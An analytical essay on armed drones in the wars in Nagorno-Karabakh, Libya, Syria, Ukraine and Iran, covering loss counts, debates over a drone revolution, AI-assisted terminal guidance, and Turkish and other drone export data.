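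The best record of the results comes from Oryx (2020), a group of volunteers who count destroyed and captured equipment from photographs and video. For most Armenian losses to drones, Oryx names the weapon responsible. It lists 19 short-range Osa and Strela-10 vehicles as destroyed by the TB2, which is most of those lost to drones. It attributes the losses of more capable systems to loitering munitions: both Tors on the list, two Kub launchers and every S-300 launcher for which it could identify a cause.

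### Infantry, mountains and Turkish help

Drones were one of several explanations for Azerbaijan's victory. Turan's *The 44-Day War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an article that an Azerbaijani news agency carried, also cites regional specialists who credit a bigger, better-equipped army and others who credit the military advisers Turkey sent.

Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed repeatedly, even though it was already using drones. The army later broke through, but it met stiff resistance and suffered several more local defeats. Azerbaijan's air force flew roughly 600 sorties with crewed aircraft. Syrian fighters recruited by Turkey fought on the front line and took heavy losses. Special forces went behind Armenian lines with laser designators and marked targets for precision strikes. Some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign, and Turkey also supplied surveillance aircraft,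 jammers and operators for them.

Geography also helped Azerbaijan. Nagorno-Karabakh is mountainous, so radars there have many blind spots, and no part of it was more than 70 kilometres from Azerbaijani territory. The defenders depended on a few roads. Azerbaijan took a mountain overlooking one of them, and its drones could then hit the traffic on that road.

The battle for the town of Shusha (Shushi to Armenians) decided the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach it. Fog came down as the attack began, so the drones could not strike the armoured vehicles of some 2,000 Armenian defenders. The attackers fought in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and portable anti-tank missiles, supported by artillery. Armenia accepted the truce soon after the town fell.

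### Counting the losses

Oryx went on adding to its list after the war as new film and photographs appeared.

| Visually confirmed losses | Armenian side | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,676 | 243 |
| Captured items within that total | 796 | 30 |
| Tanks | 255 | 62 |
| Towed guns and howitzers | 250 | 0 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 84 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 1 |
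| Trucks and other vehicles | 737 | 46 |

Nearly half of the Armenian losses on the list are captures. Drones can frighten a crew into leaving its vehicle, but capturing it takes troops on the ground. Of the 144 destroyed tanks itemised on the list, 85 are attributed to the TB2, alone or with another weapon, 13 to loitering munitions and 23 to Spike anti-tank missiles. The other 23 have no cause listed.

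Oryx counts only losses that someone photographed, so its totals are minimums. Azerbaijan had cameras over the battlefield and held the ground afterwards, so it could document Armenian wrecks far better than the Armenians could document Azerbaijani ones. The list also leaves out loitering munitions, and its total for Azerbaijan omits the eleven An-2s lost as bait. Comparing two lost TB2s with hundreds of destroyed vehicles therefore gives Azerbaijan a very favorable exchange rate, but leaves out most of the aircraft it deliberately expended.

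Early counts exaggerated the imbalance in tank losses. On 2 November 2020, The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reproduced the Oryx figures at that point, with a warning to treat them with considerable caution. They showed 177 Armenian and 26 Azerbaijani tanks lost, a ratio of nearly seven to one, while the later list gives about four to one. Foreign officers who formed their opinion during the war had the higher ratio.

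In the list as it stood in October 2021, Hecht found 563 items that drones had certainly destroyed, three-quarters of all the destroyed equipment in the photographic record. That is about 13 a day over 44 days, and even a generous extrapolation to everything Azerbaijan claimed gives only 22. Artillery made up 38 percent of the drones' targets, trucks 28 percent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 percent. Most of the strikes therefore hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front. A TB2 sometimes filmed a target while a loitering munition hit it, so some kills that observers credit to the TB2 may belong to the cheaper munition.

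The two sides' losses in soldiers were much closer than their losses in tanks. Azerbaijan's defence ministry first published a death toll in December 2020, reporting 2,783 soldiers killed. Meduza's *Azerbaijan reports 2,783 soldiers killed in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) compared this with an Armenian figure of 2,425 from mid-November, so at that point Azerbaijan had acknowledged more deaths than Armenia, even though it won the war. Later figures put the Armenian dead and missing at almost 4,000 and the Azerbaijani dead at 2,900 or more. Azerbaijan would not have lost so many soldiers if its army had merely followed its drones forward.

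### The strike videos

Most of the world saw this war through footage that Azerbaijan had chosen. According to *Drone imagery during the Second Karabakh War*, a study of the Azerbaijani defence ministry's Facebook page, the ministry posted 91 drone-strike videos there between 28 September and 9 November 2020. The videos averaged 85 seconds and drew more than 780,000 reactions in total. The government also played strike videos on digital billboards in Baku.

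The ministry aimed its Facebook page at Azerbaijanis, and the timing of its videos followed their mood. A ceasefire on 10 October angered people who wanted the army to keep fighting, and the ministry then posted videos with captions about destroying Armenian weapons used to violate the truce. After a missile attack on Ganja killed 15 civilians on 17 October, the ministry responded with several strike videos, two of them about three minutes long. When rockets killed 26 people in Barda later that month, the ministry announced in captions that the army had destroyed the launchers responsible.

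A foreign viewer of these clips saw only the drones' hits. Howitzers do not film their targets, so their share of the destruction is harder to see. Fog kept drones out of the battle of Shusha, which decided the war. Hecht compared the videos with the ministry's daily claims and found that the videos always showed fewer losses. On 9 October the ministry cut its total of destroyed tanks and armoured vehicles from 275 to 232. It also cut its total of destroyed air-defence systems to 27, from 61 two days earlier.

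The footage was still good evidence that a TB2 could find vehicles in the open, and sometimes under camouflage nets, and hit them accurately from a distance.

### Hiders and finders

The most thorough argument against a "drone revolution" is a 2022 study by Calcara and colleagues. Its co-authors include Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who also criticized Horowitz's work on suicide bombing. The study starts from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's theory of land warfare. Biddle holds that since about 1914 armies have survived modern firepower through cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between branches such as infantry and artillery, and that skill in these methods explains victory better than weapons do.

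Calcara and colleagues extend the theory to the air. Since the 1960s, better sensors and missiles have meant that a detected aircraft or radar is likely to be destroyed, so each side has to find the other while staying hidden. An air-defence radar must transmit to detect aircraft, but its signal gives away its position. An aircraft has no cover in the sky, so it needs stealth, jamming, decoys or exact knowledge of where the radars are. Drones have the same needs, and they also depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. On this theory, drones succeed when the side using them is better at hiding and finding than the defender.

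The study compares this with three claims about drones. If drones favour the attacker, they should survive over defended territory, strike targets there or destroy the air defences themselves. If they make weak and strong sides more equal, weaker sides should use them most, especially when close to defeat. If they end close combat, infantry should have less to do.

Libya fits the theory well, because the same drones failed or succeeded depending on the jammers and missiles around them. Syria, the second case, adds evidence about how fast a defender can recover. In early 2020 Turkey used drones, jamming and artillery against Syrian government forces in Idlib province and located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent orders on paper, Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage. Syrian forces with Russian short-range systems shot down ten Turkish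 drones in a few days. Elsewhere in Syria, Russian air defences disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020, many of them crude ones that rebels had sent against Russian bases.

Nagorno-Karabakh was the hardest case for the theory because drones did so well there. Calcara and colleagues attribute this to Armenia's weaknesses. It had few modern missiles, no network joining its radars and launchers, weak jamming and poorly trained crews, and it moved troops in the open in daylight. They also point out that the richer side flew the drones in Karabakh, that no side in the three wars avoided defeat by improvising a drone force, and that infantry fought at close range in all of them. They conclude that drones did not by themselves favour the attacker, put weak and strong sides on equal terms, or end close combat.

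### Where the argument is weaker

High losses do not show that a drone has failed. Tripoli lost 22 drones, at most six of them in 2019, when it was on the defensive, and 16 in the first half of 2020, when it was winning. A side can keep flying despite such losses if someone replaces the aircraft, because no pilots die with them. It would be more useful to know what each drone achieved before it was lost, but Calcara and colleagues don't have that data.

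Nagorno-Karabakh also meets the study's own test for evidence of an offensive advantage, which requires any one of three signs. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed air defences and struck defended territory, and Azerbaijan lost few TB2s. Calcara and colleagues attribute this to Armenian weakness. That may well be right, but a theory that the more proficient side wins can explain every outcome unless someone measures proficiency beforehand. Reviewers made the same criticism of Horowitz's concept of organisational capital. In Armenia's case, though, some weaknesses, such as the age of its missiles, were on record before the war.

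The evidence on skill is also more mixed than the study suggests. Calcara and colleagues blame the Armenians for poor camouflage and dispersion. Hecht disagrees, though he also thinks the role of drones was exaggerated. He argues that much of the terrain is bare, that the TB2's cameras found vehicles hidden in woods and under nets, and that troops who stay hidden cannot bring up reinforcements or counter-attack. If he is right, better field discipline would have saved some vehicles but would not have solved the problem. The study also describes a Russian jammer, the Polye-21, as very effective late in the war, citing CSIS, but CSIS's analysts wrote that it disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for only four days. After the defeat, Arayik Harutyunyan, who led the Karabakh Armenians, spoke of having held off the drones "for several days", according to the Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank.

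Calcara and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt that drones beat well-defended armies, but most buyers care more about the humbler claim that drones give poorer states useful air power. Few weapons win wars by themselves, and a tank without infantry, fuel or air cover does badly too. Hecht judges that Azerbaijan would not have succeeded as it did without drones. He expects drones to change tactics little but to greatly change who can have air power, because a state that cannot afford a full air force can now buy part of one. Nothing in the three cases contradicts this, so in the terms of the earlier calculation, the study barely changes how likely the humbler claim is.

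### What neither war tested

The two wars and the Syrian campaigns put several kinds of drones against several kinds of defence.

| Episode | Drones and their support | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Libya, 2019 | TB2s with little support | Pantsirs | Tripoli's drone campaign stopped |
| Western Libya, first half of 2020 | TB2s with jamming, artillery and air cover | Pantsirs under jamming | Tripoli won, but lost 16 TB2s |
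| Russian bases in Syria, 2018–2020 | Mostly improvised rebel drones | Russian crews with missiles and jammers | The crews stopped most of the attacks |
| Idlib, early 2020 | Turkish drones with jamming and artillery | Syrian crews, some with Russian short-range systems | Heavy Syrian losses, then a quick recovery |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | TB2s and loitering munitions with bait and jamming | Mostly old Soviet missiles and a few Tors | Armenian air defence collapsed |

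No row in the table covers well-supported drones facing a modern air defence with skilled crews and long-range and short-range systems that share data and cover one another. The Pantsir comes closest to such a defence, and the Libyan evidence on it is mixed. A NATO or Chinese planner could learn from these wars that old or scattered air defences will not stop a TB2, but very little about how their own would perform. Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones of the TB2's class, so their findings do not settle much about swarms or cheap FPV drones. The wars also did not show how well software chooses targets, because people chose nearly all of them.

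Both campaigns were also short. In May 2020 Haftar's Pantsir crews learned to switch off their radars and aim with cameras, and they shot down several Turkish drones, but too late to change the result. The Armenians had only begun to jam the drones effectively when they lost Shusha. Observers of both campaigns saw the attacker's advantage near its peak and had to guess how long it would have lasted against an enemy with more time, more missiles and better crews. Ukraine also had Turkish TB2 drones when Russia invaded in February 2022.

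## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran showed

Ukraine first attacked with a TB2 in October 2021, when a crew destroyed a howitzer belonging to Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas. Russia invaded four months later. Its army was large and had modern air defences, many jammers and enough time to correct its mistakes, and the TB2 had not faced such an opponent in Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh. Both armies have since tried one kind of drone after another, and later results have often contradicted the lessons of earlier ones.

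### The TB2's rise and retreat

In the first weeks of the invasion, TB2s attacked the long Russian columns on the roads to Kyiv. Later they hit ships and positions around Snake Island in the Black Sea. Videos of the strikes spread widely, and a Ukrainian artist's song about the drone went viral. *Ukraine's TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again*, a 2025 article from the American defence news site TWZ, calls the attacks on the columns pivotal. Analysts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that Russian air defence and jamming were relatively disorganised then. For a short time, the drones had conditions much like those over Karabakh.

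*Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 Returns to Combat*, an article from the Ukrainian state outlet United24 Media, reports that by mid-2022 Russia had improved its jamming and layered its air defences, and large, slow aircraft struggled to survive near the front. Business Insider reported in May 2023 that the TB2 had largely disappeared from the battlefield by the end of 2022. Ukraine had received about 60 of the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just brought back its Bayraktar TB-2 drones*, and Oryx found visual proof of at least 26 losses. TWZ dates that total to March 2022, which would mean that Russia destroyed 26 drones in about five weeks. United24 Media dates it to 2023, which is more likely because Oryx keeps adding to its lists under their original dates.

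A Ukrainian commander named Valiukh said in autumn 2023 that the last TB2 drone flight he had seen lasted 30 minutes, although the aircraft can stay up for 27 hours. Defense News' *Are the once vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (2023) reports that Haluk Bayraktar, chief executive of the manufacturer, Baykar, responded that a lack of videos did not prove a lack of use. Ukraine was indeed still flying TB2s for reconnaissance, using their good cameras to find targets for other drones while staying out of range of Russian missiles. But the TB2 had become famous for destroying vehicles, which it could now seldom do near the front.

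Other drones were also lost quickly in 2022. Plakoudas and Sofitis examined the TB2's record in the *RUSI Journal* in 2023. They cite estimates from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that only about a third of drone missions succeeded early in the war and that a fixed-wing drone lasted about six flights. They conclude that the TB2 did less in Ukraine than people had expected. Baykar still had its best sales year up to then in 2022.

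The TB2 resumed attack missions on a small scale in the summer of 2025. In June the Ukrainian navy published footage of one hitting a Russian landing craft off the Kherson coast, and over the next few months TB2s struck at least two small boats in the same area. The aircraft had changed little. Ukrainian and Russian sources both attributed its return to Ukraine's months-long campaign to destroy Russian radars and missile launchers in Crimea and the Kherson region.

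The war in Ukraine tested whether cheap drones beat well-defended armies, at least for drones of the TB2's size, which the war in Karabakh could not do. The drones failed, and in the earlier worked example this cuts the probability of that claim from 0.27 to 0.11. The weaker claim, that drones give a poorer state useful air power, still holds if somebody breaks the defences first or the enemy neglects them.

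### Cheaper drones in larger numbers

The drones that replaced the TB2 at the front are so cheap that their crews expect to lose every one. Russia's best-known loitering munition, the Lancet, is one of them, though it costs far more than an FPV drone. In the second half of 2023 Russian developers added machine vision, software that recognises objects in a camera picture. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 study by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, promised an equivalent in February 2024 and that Ukrainian forces showed drones with machine vision a month later. Mass production took longer. It also reports that Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025.

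FPV production grew far more. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million. Molloy calls this a 900 percent increase, but it is a 900-fold increase. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts 2024 production at more than 1.5 million FPV drones and about 2 million drones of all kinds.

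These figures measure output, and use was lower. Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption in 2025 at an average of more than 200,000 a month, or about 2.4 million over the year, little more than half of the 4.5 million reportedly produced. Some of the rest may have gone into stock or failed inspection, or the 4.5 million may be closer to what the industry could make than to what it made. Molloy's forecast for 2026 also doesn't match that figure. Molloy writes that with enough foreign funding the industry could double its output, potentially to 20 million a year, but twice 4.5 million is only 9 million.

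Firmer evidence for 2026 comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which compared its procurement agency's drone orders and deliveries with those in the same period of 2025. The agency had contracted for 5.5 times as many drones and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reported the figures in October under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline is imprecise because the ministry counted deliveries to one agency rather than total production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent.

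### How much of the damage drones do

Estimates of the drones' share of Russian losses range from 60 to 95 percent, mainly because they count different things. The Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2025) and Molloy both cite other sources for their figures. The Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Independent gives its figure as background in a 2026 analysis. The highest estimate comes from Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, who was calling for an "Army of Robots" when he gave it (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

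| Estimate | Date | Drones' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molloy | Mid-2026 | 60–70% | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed |
| OSW | October 2025 | 70–80% | Russian soldiers killed or wounded |
| Molloy | Mid-2026 | About 80% | Battlefield casualties |
| Kyiv Independent | 2026 | Around 80% | Battlefield casualties |
| OSW | October 2025 | Nearly 85% | Russian targets destroyed at the front |
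| Fedorov, in Thomas | September 2026 | 95% | Strikes on the battlefield |

Fedorov's number can be right without contradicting the others, since many strikes miss or do little damage. The shares of equipment are harder to determine, because a drone may burn a tank that a mine has already stopped, and the drone's camera records only the drone strike.

Drones' share of the damage also depends on how much an army uses its other weapons. OSW notes that drones often made up for Ukraine's shortages of artillery shells and air-defence systems. If an army fires fewer shells, the drones' share rises even when each drone is no more effective than before. A foreign army with full ammunition depots should therefore expect a lower share than Ukraine's 80 percent.

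Absolute counts avoid that problem but have others. In late October, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reported 302,000 Russian casualties from attack drones since January, or about 1,000 a day. Earlier that month, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, reported 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in five days, or about 540 a day. That branch flies only some of Ukraine's drones, so the two counts are reasonably consistent.

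Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, says that his pilots count only losses verified in Delta, the military's digital battle map, and that the true toll is higher (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). Film is better evidence than a claim, but the count could also be too high if two crews record the same soldier or a man who seems badly hurt walks away. Both counts come from one side in the war.

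Ukraine's claim of about 30,000 casualties a month in 2026 is at least plausible in size. CSIS's interviewees said that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time. At that rate, the 200,000 drones a month Ukraine received in 2025 would produce 20,000 to 30,000 successful strikes a month, and it was receiving many more drones in 2026.

### Long-range attack drones and interceptors

Longer-range one-way attack drones have followed the same logic. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly to targets more than 1,000 kilometres away. An onboard computer matches sensor readings against stored satellite and terrain data, so jamming of satellite navigation does not stop the drone. People still plan the route in detail and, according to CSIS, steer most of the final approach.

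RUSI researchers estimate that around 10 percent of strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Euromaidan Press (2025), reporting on the same research, explains that Russia concentrates radars, missiles and guns around its most important sites and stops the great majority of drones there, but cannot defend everywhere.

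A 10 percent arrival rate would have ended a campaign with reusable TB2 drones within days, but it can be acceptable for one-way drones. Ukrainian officers told the RUSI researchers that Russia often intercepts more than half of the Storm Shadow cruise missiles and similar weapons fired at it. If just under half get through, a missile is about five times as likely to arrive as a drone with a 10 percent arrival rate. Leaving aside the missile's heavier warhead, the drone is the cheaper way to hit a target if the missile costs more than five times as much.

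The same arithmetic applies when Ukraine is defending. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its attacks in 2026 with conventional and jet-powered drones, and how Ukraine developed drones that chase and destroy them. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that Ukraine was now shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, but he called the 20 percent that still got through "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey of the conflicts of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles.

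### Jammers, cables and software

Most small drones depend on a radio link, so each army jams the other's links and tries to protect its own. When jammers covered the usual frequencies, pilots moved to new ones and to digital links that hop between frequencies, so defenders needed more jammers to cover a wider band. Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the Unmanned Systems Forces before Brovdi, said that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

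One way to defeat jamming is to give up radio. A growing number of drones trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that carries the picture and the pilot's commands. Jammers cannot disrupt this link. The cable limits where the drone can go, but the pilot keeps full control until impact. The other way is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. This works if the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. Because the cable defeats jamming and keeps a person at the controls, jamming need not push armies towards weapons that choose their own targets, though many people assume it must.

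Targeting software can be fooled. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat, so developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage.

Russia's loss of Starlink satellite internet in early 2026 gave unusually clear evidence of how much the drones still relied on their pilots. SpaceX cut off Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this soon weakened Russia's attacks on Ukrainian supply routes far behind the front, and Russian forces began looking for other links. Drones that could find and choose targets by themselves would have been affected much less.

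Foreign manufacturers learned about jamming from failures in Ukraine. Skydio, an American company, had designed an early drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and the drone failed badly there. The company's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and built a new model that could change frequencies and navigate without satellites.

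### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

The most quoted figure about AI on these drones is that it raises the share reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that a CSIS report "found" this. The stated basis in that report, by Kateryna Bondar (March 2025), is that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. The report cites no trial and doesn't give the number of flights or describe the targets. Some of the companies interviewed sell the guidance modules.

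The same study concludes that autonomous navigation makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed". That matches a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, but a rise from 10 percent would make success seven or eight times as likely.

The size of the improvement also depends on how often pilots succeed without the software. Bondar's interviewees said that very skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software would help them much less. A separate RUSI study concluded that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Compared with the 20 to 40 percent that did, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be an improvement of roughly two to four times. Greenwood cites the RUSI study in *What Military Revolution?* to argue that drones have changed war by evolution rather than revolution.

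A weapon that reaches its target may not destroy it. CSIS notes that the software is good at hitting a tank but cannot reliably hit its weakest point, and Steckler also warns that precision remains low.

There are still good reasons to think the software helps a lot. It takes over where the radio link is most likely to fail. CSIS's interviewees also said a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This agrees with the success rates, but both sets of figures probably come from the same people. So there is good evidence that the software helps, but not for any particular estimate of how much. A ministry that plans its purchases around the 75 percent figure is relying on an estimate made under Ukrainian conditions in early 2025 by people who use or sell the product.

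### How autonomous the weapons are now

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, concluded in August 2026 that all uncrewed systems in the war still require at least one human pilot, and many require a crew. Many FPV drones carry some AI, but the pilot's skill still limits how well most of them perform. He counts automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and navigation without satellites as real advances, though American weapons have used versions of each for decades. These technologies are now cheaper and more widely used. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone. Its chief executive, who has a commercial interest in promoting autonomy, said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated".

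A month after Steckler's paper, *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, also concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026) argues in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that the war is hurrying both sides toward full autonomy, which is consistent with UNN's conclusion.

A drone that needs a pilot can still be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, so Steckler's finding does not necessarily conflict with the swarm near Bakhmut that identified and killed soldiers about two years earlier. Software made by ZIR, another Ukrainian company, comes close to meeting that definition. According to CSIS, it recognises infantry, trucks and tanks, and can be sent to find and attack targets in a set zone without radio contact. CSIS nevertheless judged in 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the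 battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack. It seems that weapons which choose their own targets have appeared in isolated cases, while almost all of the millions of drones in use attack what a person has picked.

Most of Ukraine's drones had no AI software in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to half a percent of the roughly 2 million drones it made.

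Some technical obstacles are hard to overcome. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Software also has difficulty telling a working vehicle from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Larger drones can carry better sensors and computers, but they cost more, and armies can use millions of drones because they are cheap.

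In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered every machine remotely, yet commentators called the attack a seminal moment.

Partial autonomy may matter most for how fast the skill of using FPV drones spreads. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that many armies will own these drones long before they can use them well. A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that operators can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas manual flying took long practice. If so, terminal guidance removes part of the training barrier that should slow late adopters. They would still need the rest of the crew, and people to repair the drones and update the software.

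### The 2026 war with Iran

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran was mainly fought with aircraft, missiles and long-range drones. US forces used AI to help process targets and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler judges that they struggled to achieve favourable strategic or operational results with bombing on this scale.

Iran and the United States both used one-way attack drones. Iran fired Shahed drones, a design Russia had already adopted for its attacks on Ukraine. The United States used LUCAS, a cheap drone that American engineers modelled on the Shahed. Realists would expect even the world's richest military to copy a poorer enemy's weapon after a successful demonstration, though the United States took several years to do so.

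Defenders struggled with the cost of shooting down drones. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and common estimates for a Shahed drone run from $20,000 to $50,000, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. The more serious limit is the number of interceptors in stock, since factories make them slowly and an attacker can use cheap drones to empty the launchers before sending ballistic missiles.

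Ukraine faced mass drone attacks first and built cheap interceptor drones in response. Other countries were taking notice months before the war with Iran. In November 2025, NATO forces held a live-fire demonstration in Poland of Merops, an anti-drone system that uses AI to guide small interceptors. The Iran war made the case for such weapons more urgent for states that had thought of mass drone attacks as a Ukrainian problem. It also makes their later decisions harder to interpret, because an order for interceptors in 2026 could be a response to either war.

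## Who bought armed drones and loitering munitions, and when

Sales of military drones were already climbing before Azerbaijan's victory in 2020. Sanders, Butchart and colleagues, in *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, counted 736 drones and loitering munitions transferred between countries in 2001–2010, and 1,734 in the following decade. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, paid for the study. According to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019.

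Countries acquired armed drones faster after the 2020 wars, as would be expected if the wars had an effect. By Drone Wars UK's count of November 2026, 24 countries have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, or about four a year from a single seller. Eight more that already had armed drones have imported Turkish ones in the same period. This count and the earlier one come from different researchers using different definitions, so the apparent doubling of the rate is only a rough estimate.

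### What the transfer records show

The CNAS drone dataset contains 633 transfers of military drones of every size, armed or not, between 1995 and 1 September 2023. Transfers include government and commercial sales, leases, gifts, cases in which one owner passed drones on to another, and deals still in progress. The dataset counts deals rather than aircraft, so a purchase of two drones can count as much as the purchase of a fleet. Roughly 40 percent of the transfers went to Europe, and 134 went to the Middle East.

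By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of armed drones. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six got Turkish TB2s. From 2018 on, Turkey, China and the United States together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

Baykar, the TB2's manufacturer, has since wrongly cited the 65 percent as Turkey's share of the global drone export market. The figure covers only armed drones and only three sellers, and Israel isn't one of them. Israel's Ministry of Defense reported in *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* that drones made up a quarter of the $12.5 billion in export agreements that Israel signed in 2022. That is about $3.1 billion, while Baykar reported $1.18 billion in exports that year. Agreements and revenue are different measures,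 and the Israeli number includes unarmed drones, but Turkey didn't dominate the whole market.

The change was sharpest in Africa. CNAS gives an average of roughly two transfers a year to the continent from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. The dataset's totals imply a steeper, roughly tenfold rise. Of the 84 transfers to Africa, 33 took place before 2020, or 1.3 a year, and 51 took place from 2020 on, or about 14 a year.

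January 2020 is too early to start the "after" period in a comparison of drone purchases, because the Tripoli government's successful offensive began in late March of that year and the war in Nagorno-Karabakh in late September. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises 234 procurement records that the magazine Military Africa collected from 34 African countries. Of the 1,959 drones in them, 1,054 date from 2020 or later. The busiest year was 2022, with 247 drones, followed by 2020, with 237. Governments must have decided on most of those 2020 purchases before any footage from Karabakh existed.

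China ranks first in Military Africa's data by number of aircraft supplied over the whole period. It supplied 587 drones to 20 African countries, compared with 325 from Israel and 291 from Turkey. Turkey leads in the number of recent armed-drone deals, but there may still be more Chinese drones in Africa.

### What the seller reports

The most detailed timeline of TB2 sales comes from Baykar, the drone's manufacturer. Baykar publishes how many countries have signed contracts and how much it earns abroad, but it often doesn't name the buyer. For example, it withheld the country's name when it announced its 13th customer in October 2021 (Daily Sabah, *Turkish drone magnate Baykar inks 13th export deal*, 2021). All the figures in the table below come from Baykar. Those for 2021 and June 2022 are from Turkish press reports of its announcements, including Daily Sabah's *Baykar becomes top exporter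 in Türkiye's defense, aerospace sector*, and the rest are from Baykar (2023) and Baykar (2026).

| Year | Baykar's export revenue | Countries with TB2 contracts (running total) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $664 million | 13 in October |
| 2022 | $1.18 billion | 21 in June |
| 2023 | $1.8 billion | 28 in January |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | not given |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | 36 at the end of the year |

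Outside counts broadly support Baykar's customer totals. *An International Export Success* (Mitzer and Oliemans, 2021), a page on the Oryx site, listed 31 countries with TB2s in service or on order by September 2022. That is more than Baykar claimed four months later, perhaps because the page included deals the company had not announced. Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, reported in *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) that at least 26 states had Turkish drones in December 2023 and seven more were awaiting delivery. That same month a Baykar executive said the company had exported armed drones to 33 countries, which equals Crisis Group's two figures combined, so the executive was probably counting contracts rather than deliveries. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Crisis Group included drones from other Turkish manufacturers.

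Baykar's revenue figures are harder to check. *Turkey's Drone Industry at a Strategic Crossroads* (Eralp, 2026) gives $1.2 billion for 2023, which is almost certainly the 2022 figure. Revenue also includes much more than aircraft. Croatia's contract for six TB2s came to about $95 million with weapons, maintenance and training, or nearly $16 million per drone, while the aircraft itself costs around $5 million. Dividing Baykar's revenue by the price of a TB2 would therefore give about three times too many drones.

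Most TB2 buyers signed contracts after the war in Karabakh. At least four had ordered or received the drone before it: Qatar, Ukraine, the Tripoli government and Azerbaijan. Thirteen had signed by October 2021. The total rose by 15 over the next 15 months, then by only eight over the following three years. Baykar's revenue kept rising after new orders slowed because the company was still delivering on earlier contracts and had begun selling a larger drone, the Akinci, to 16 countries.

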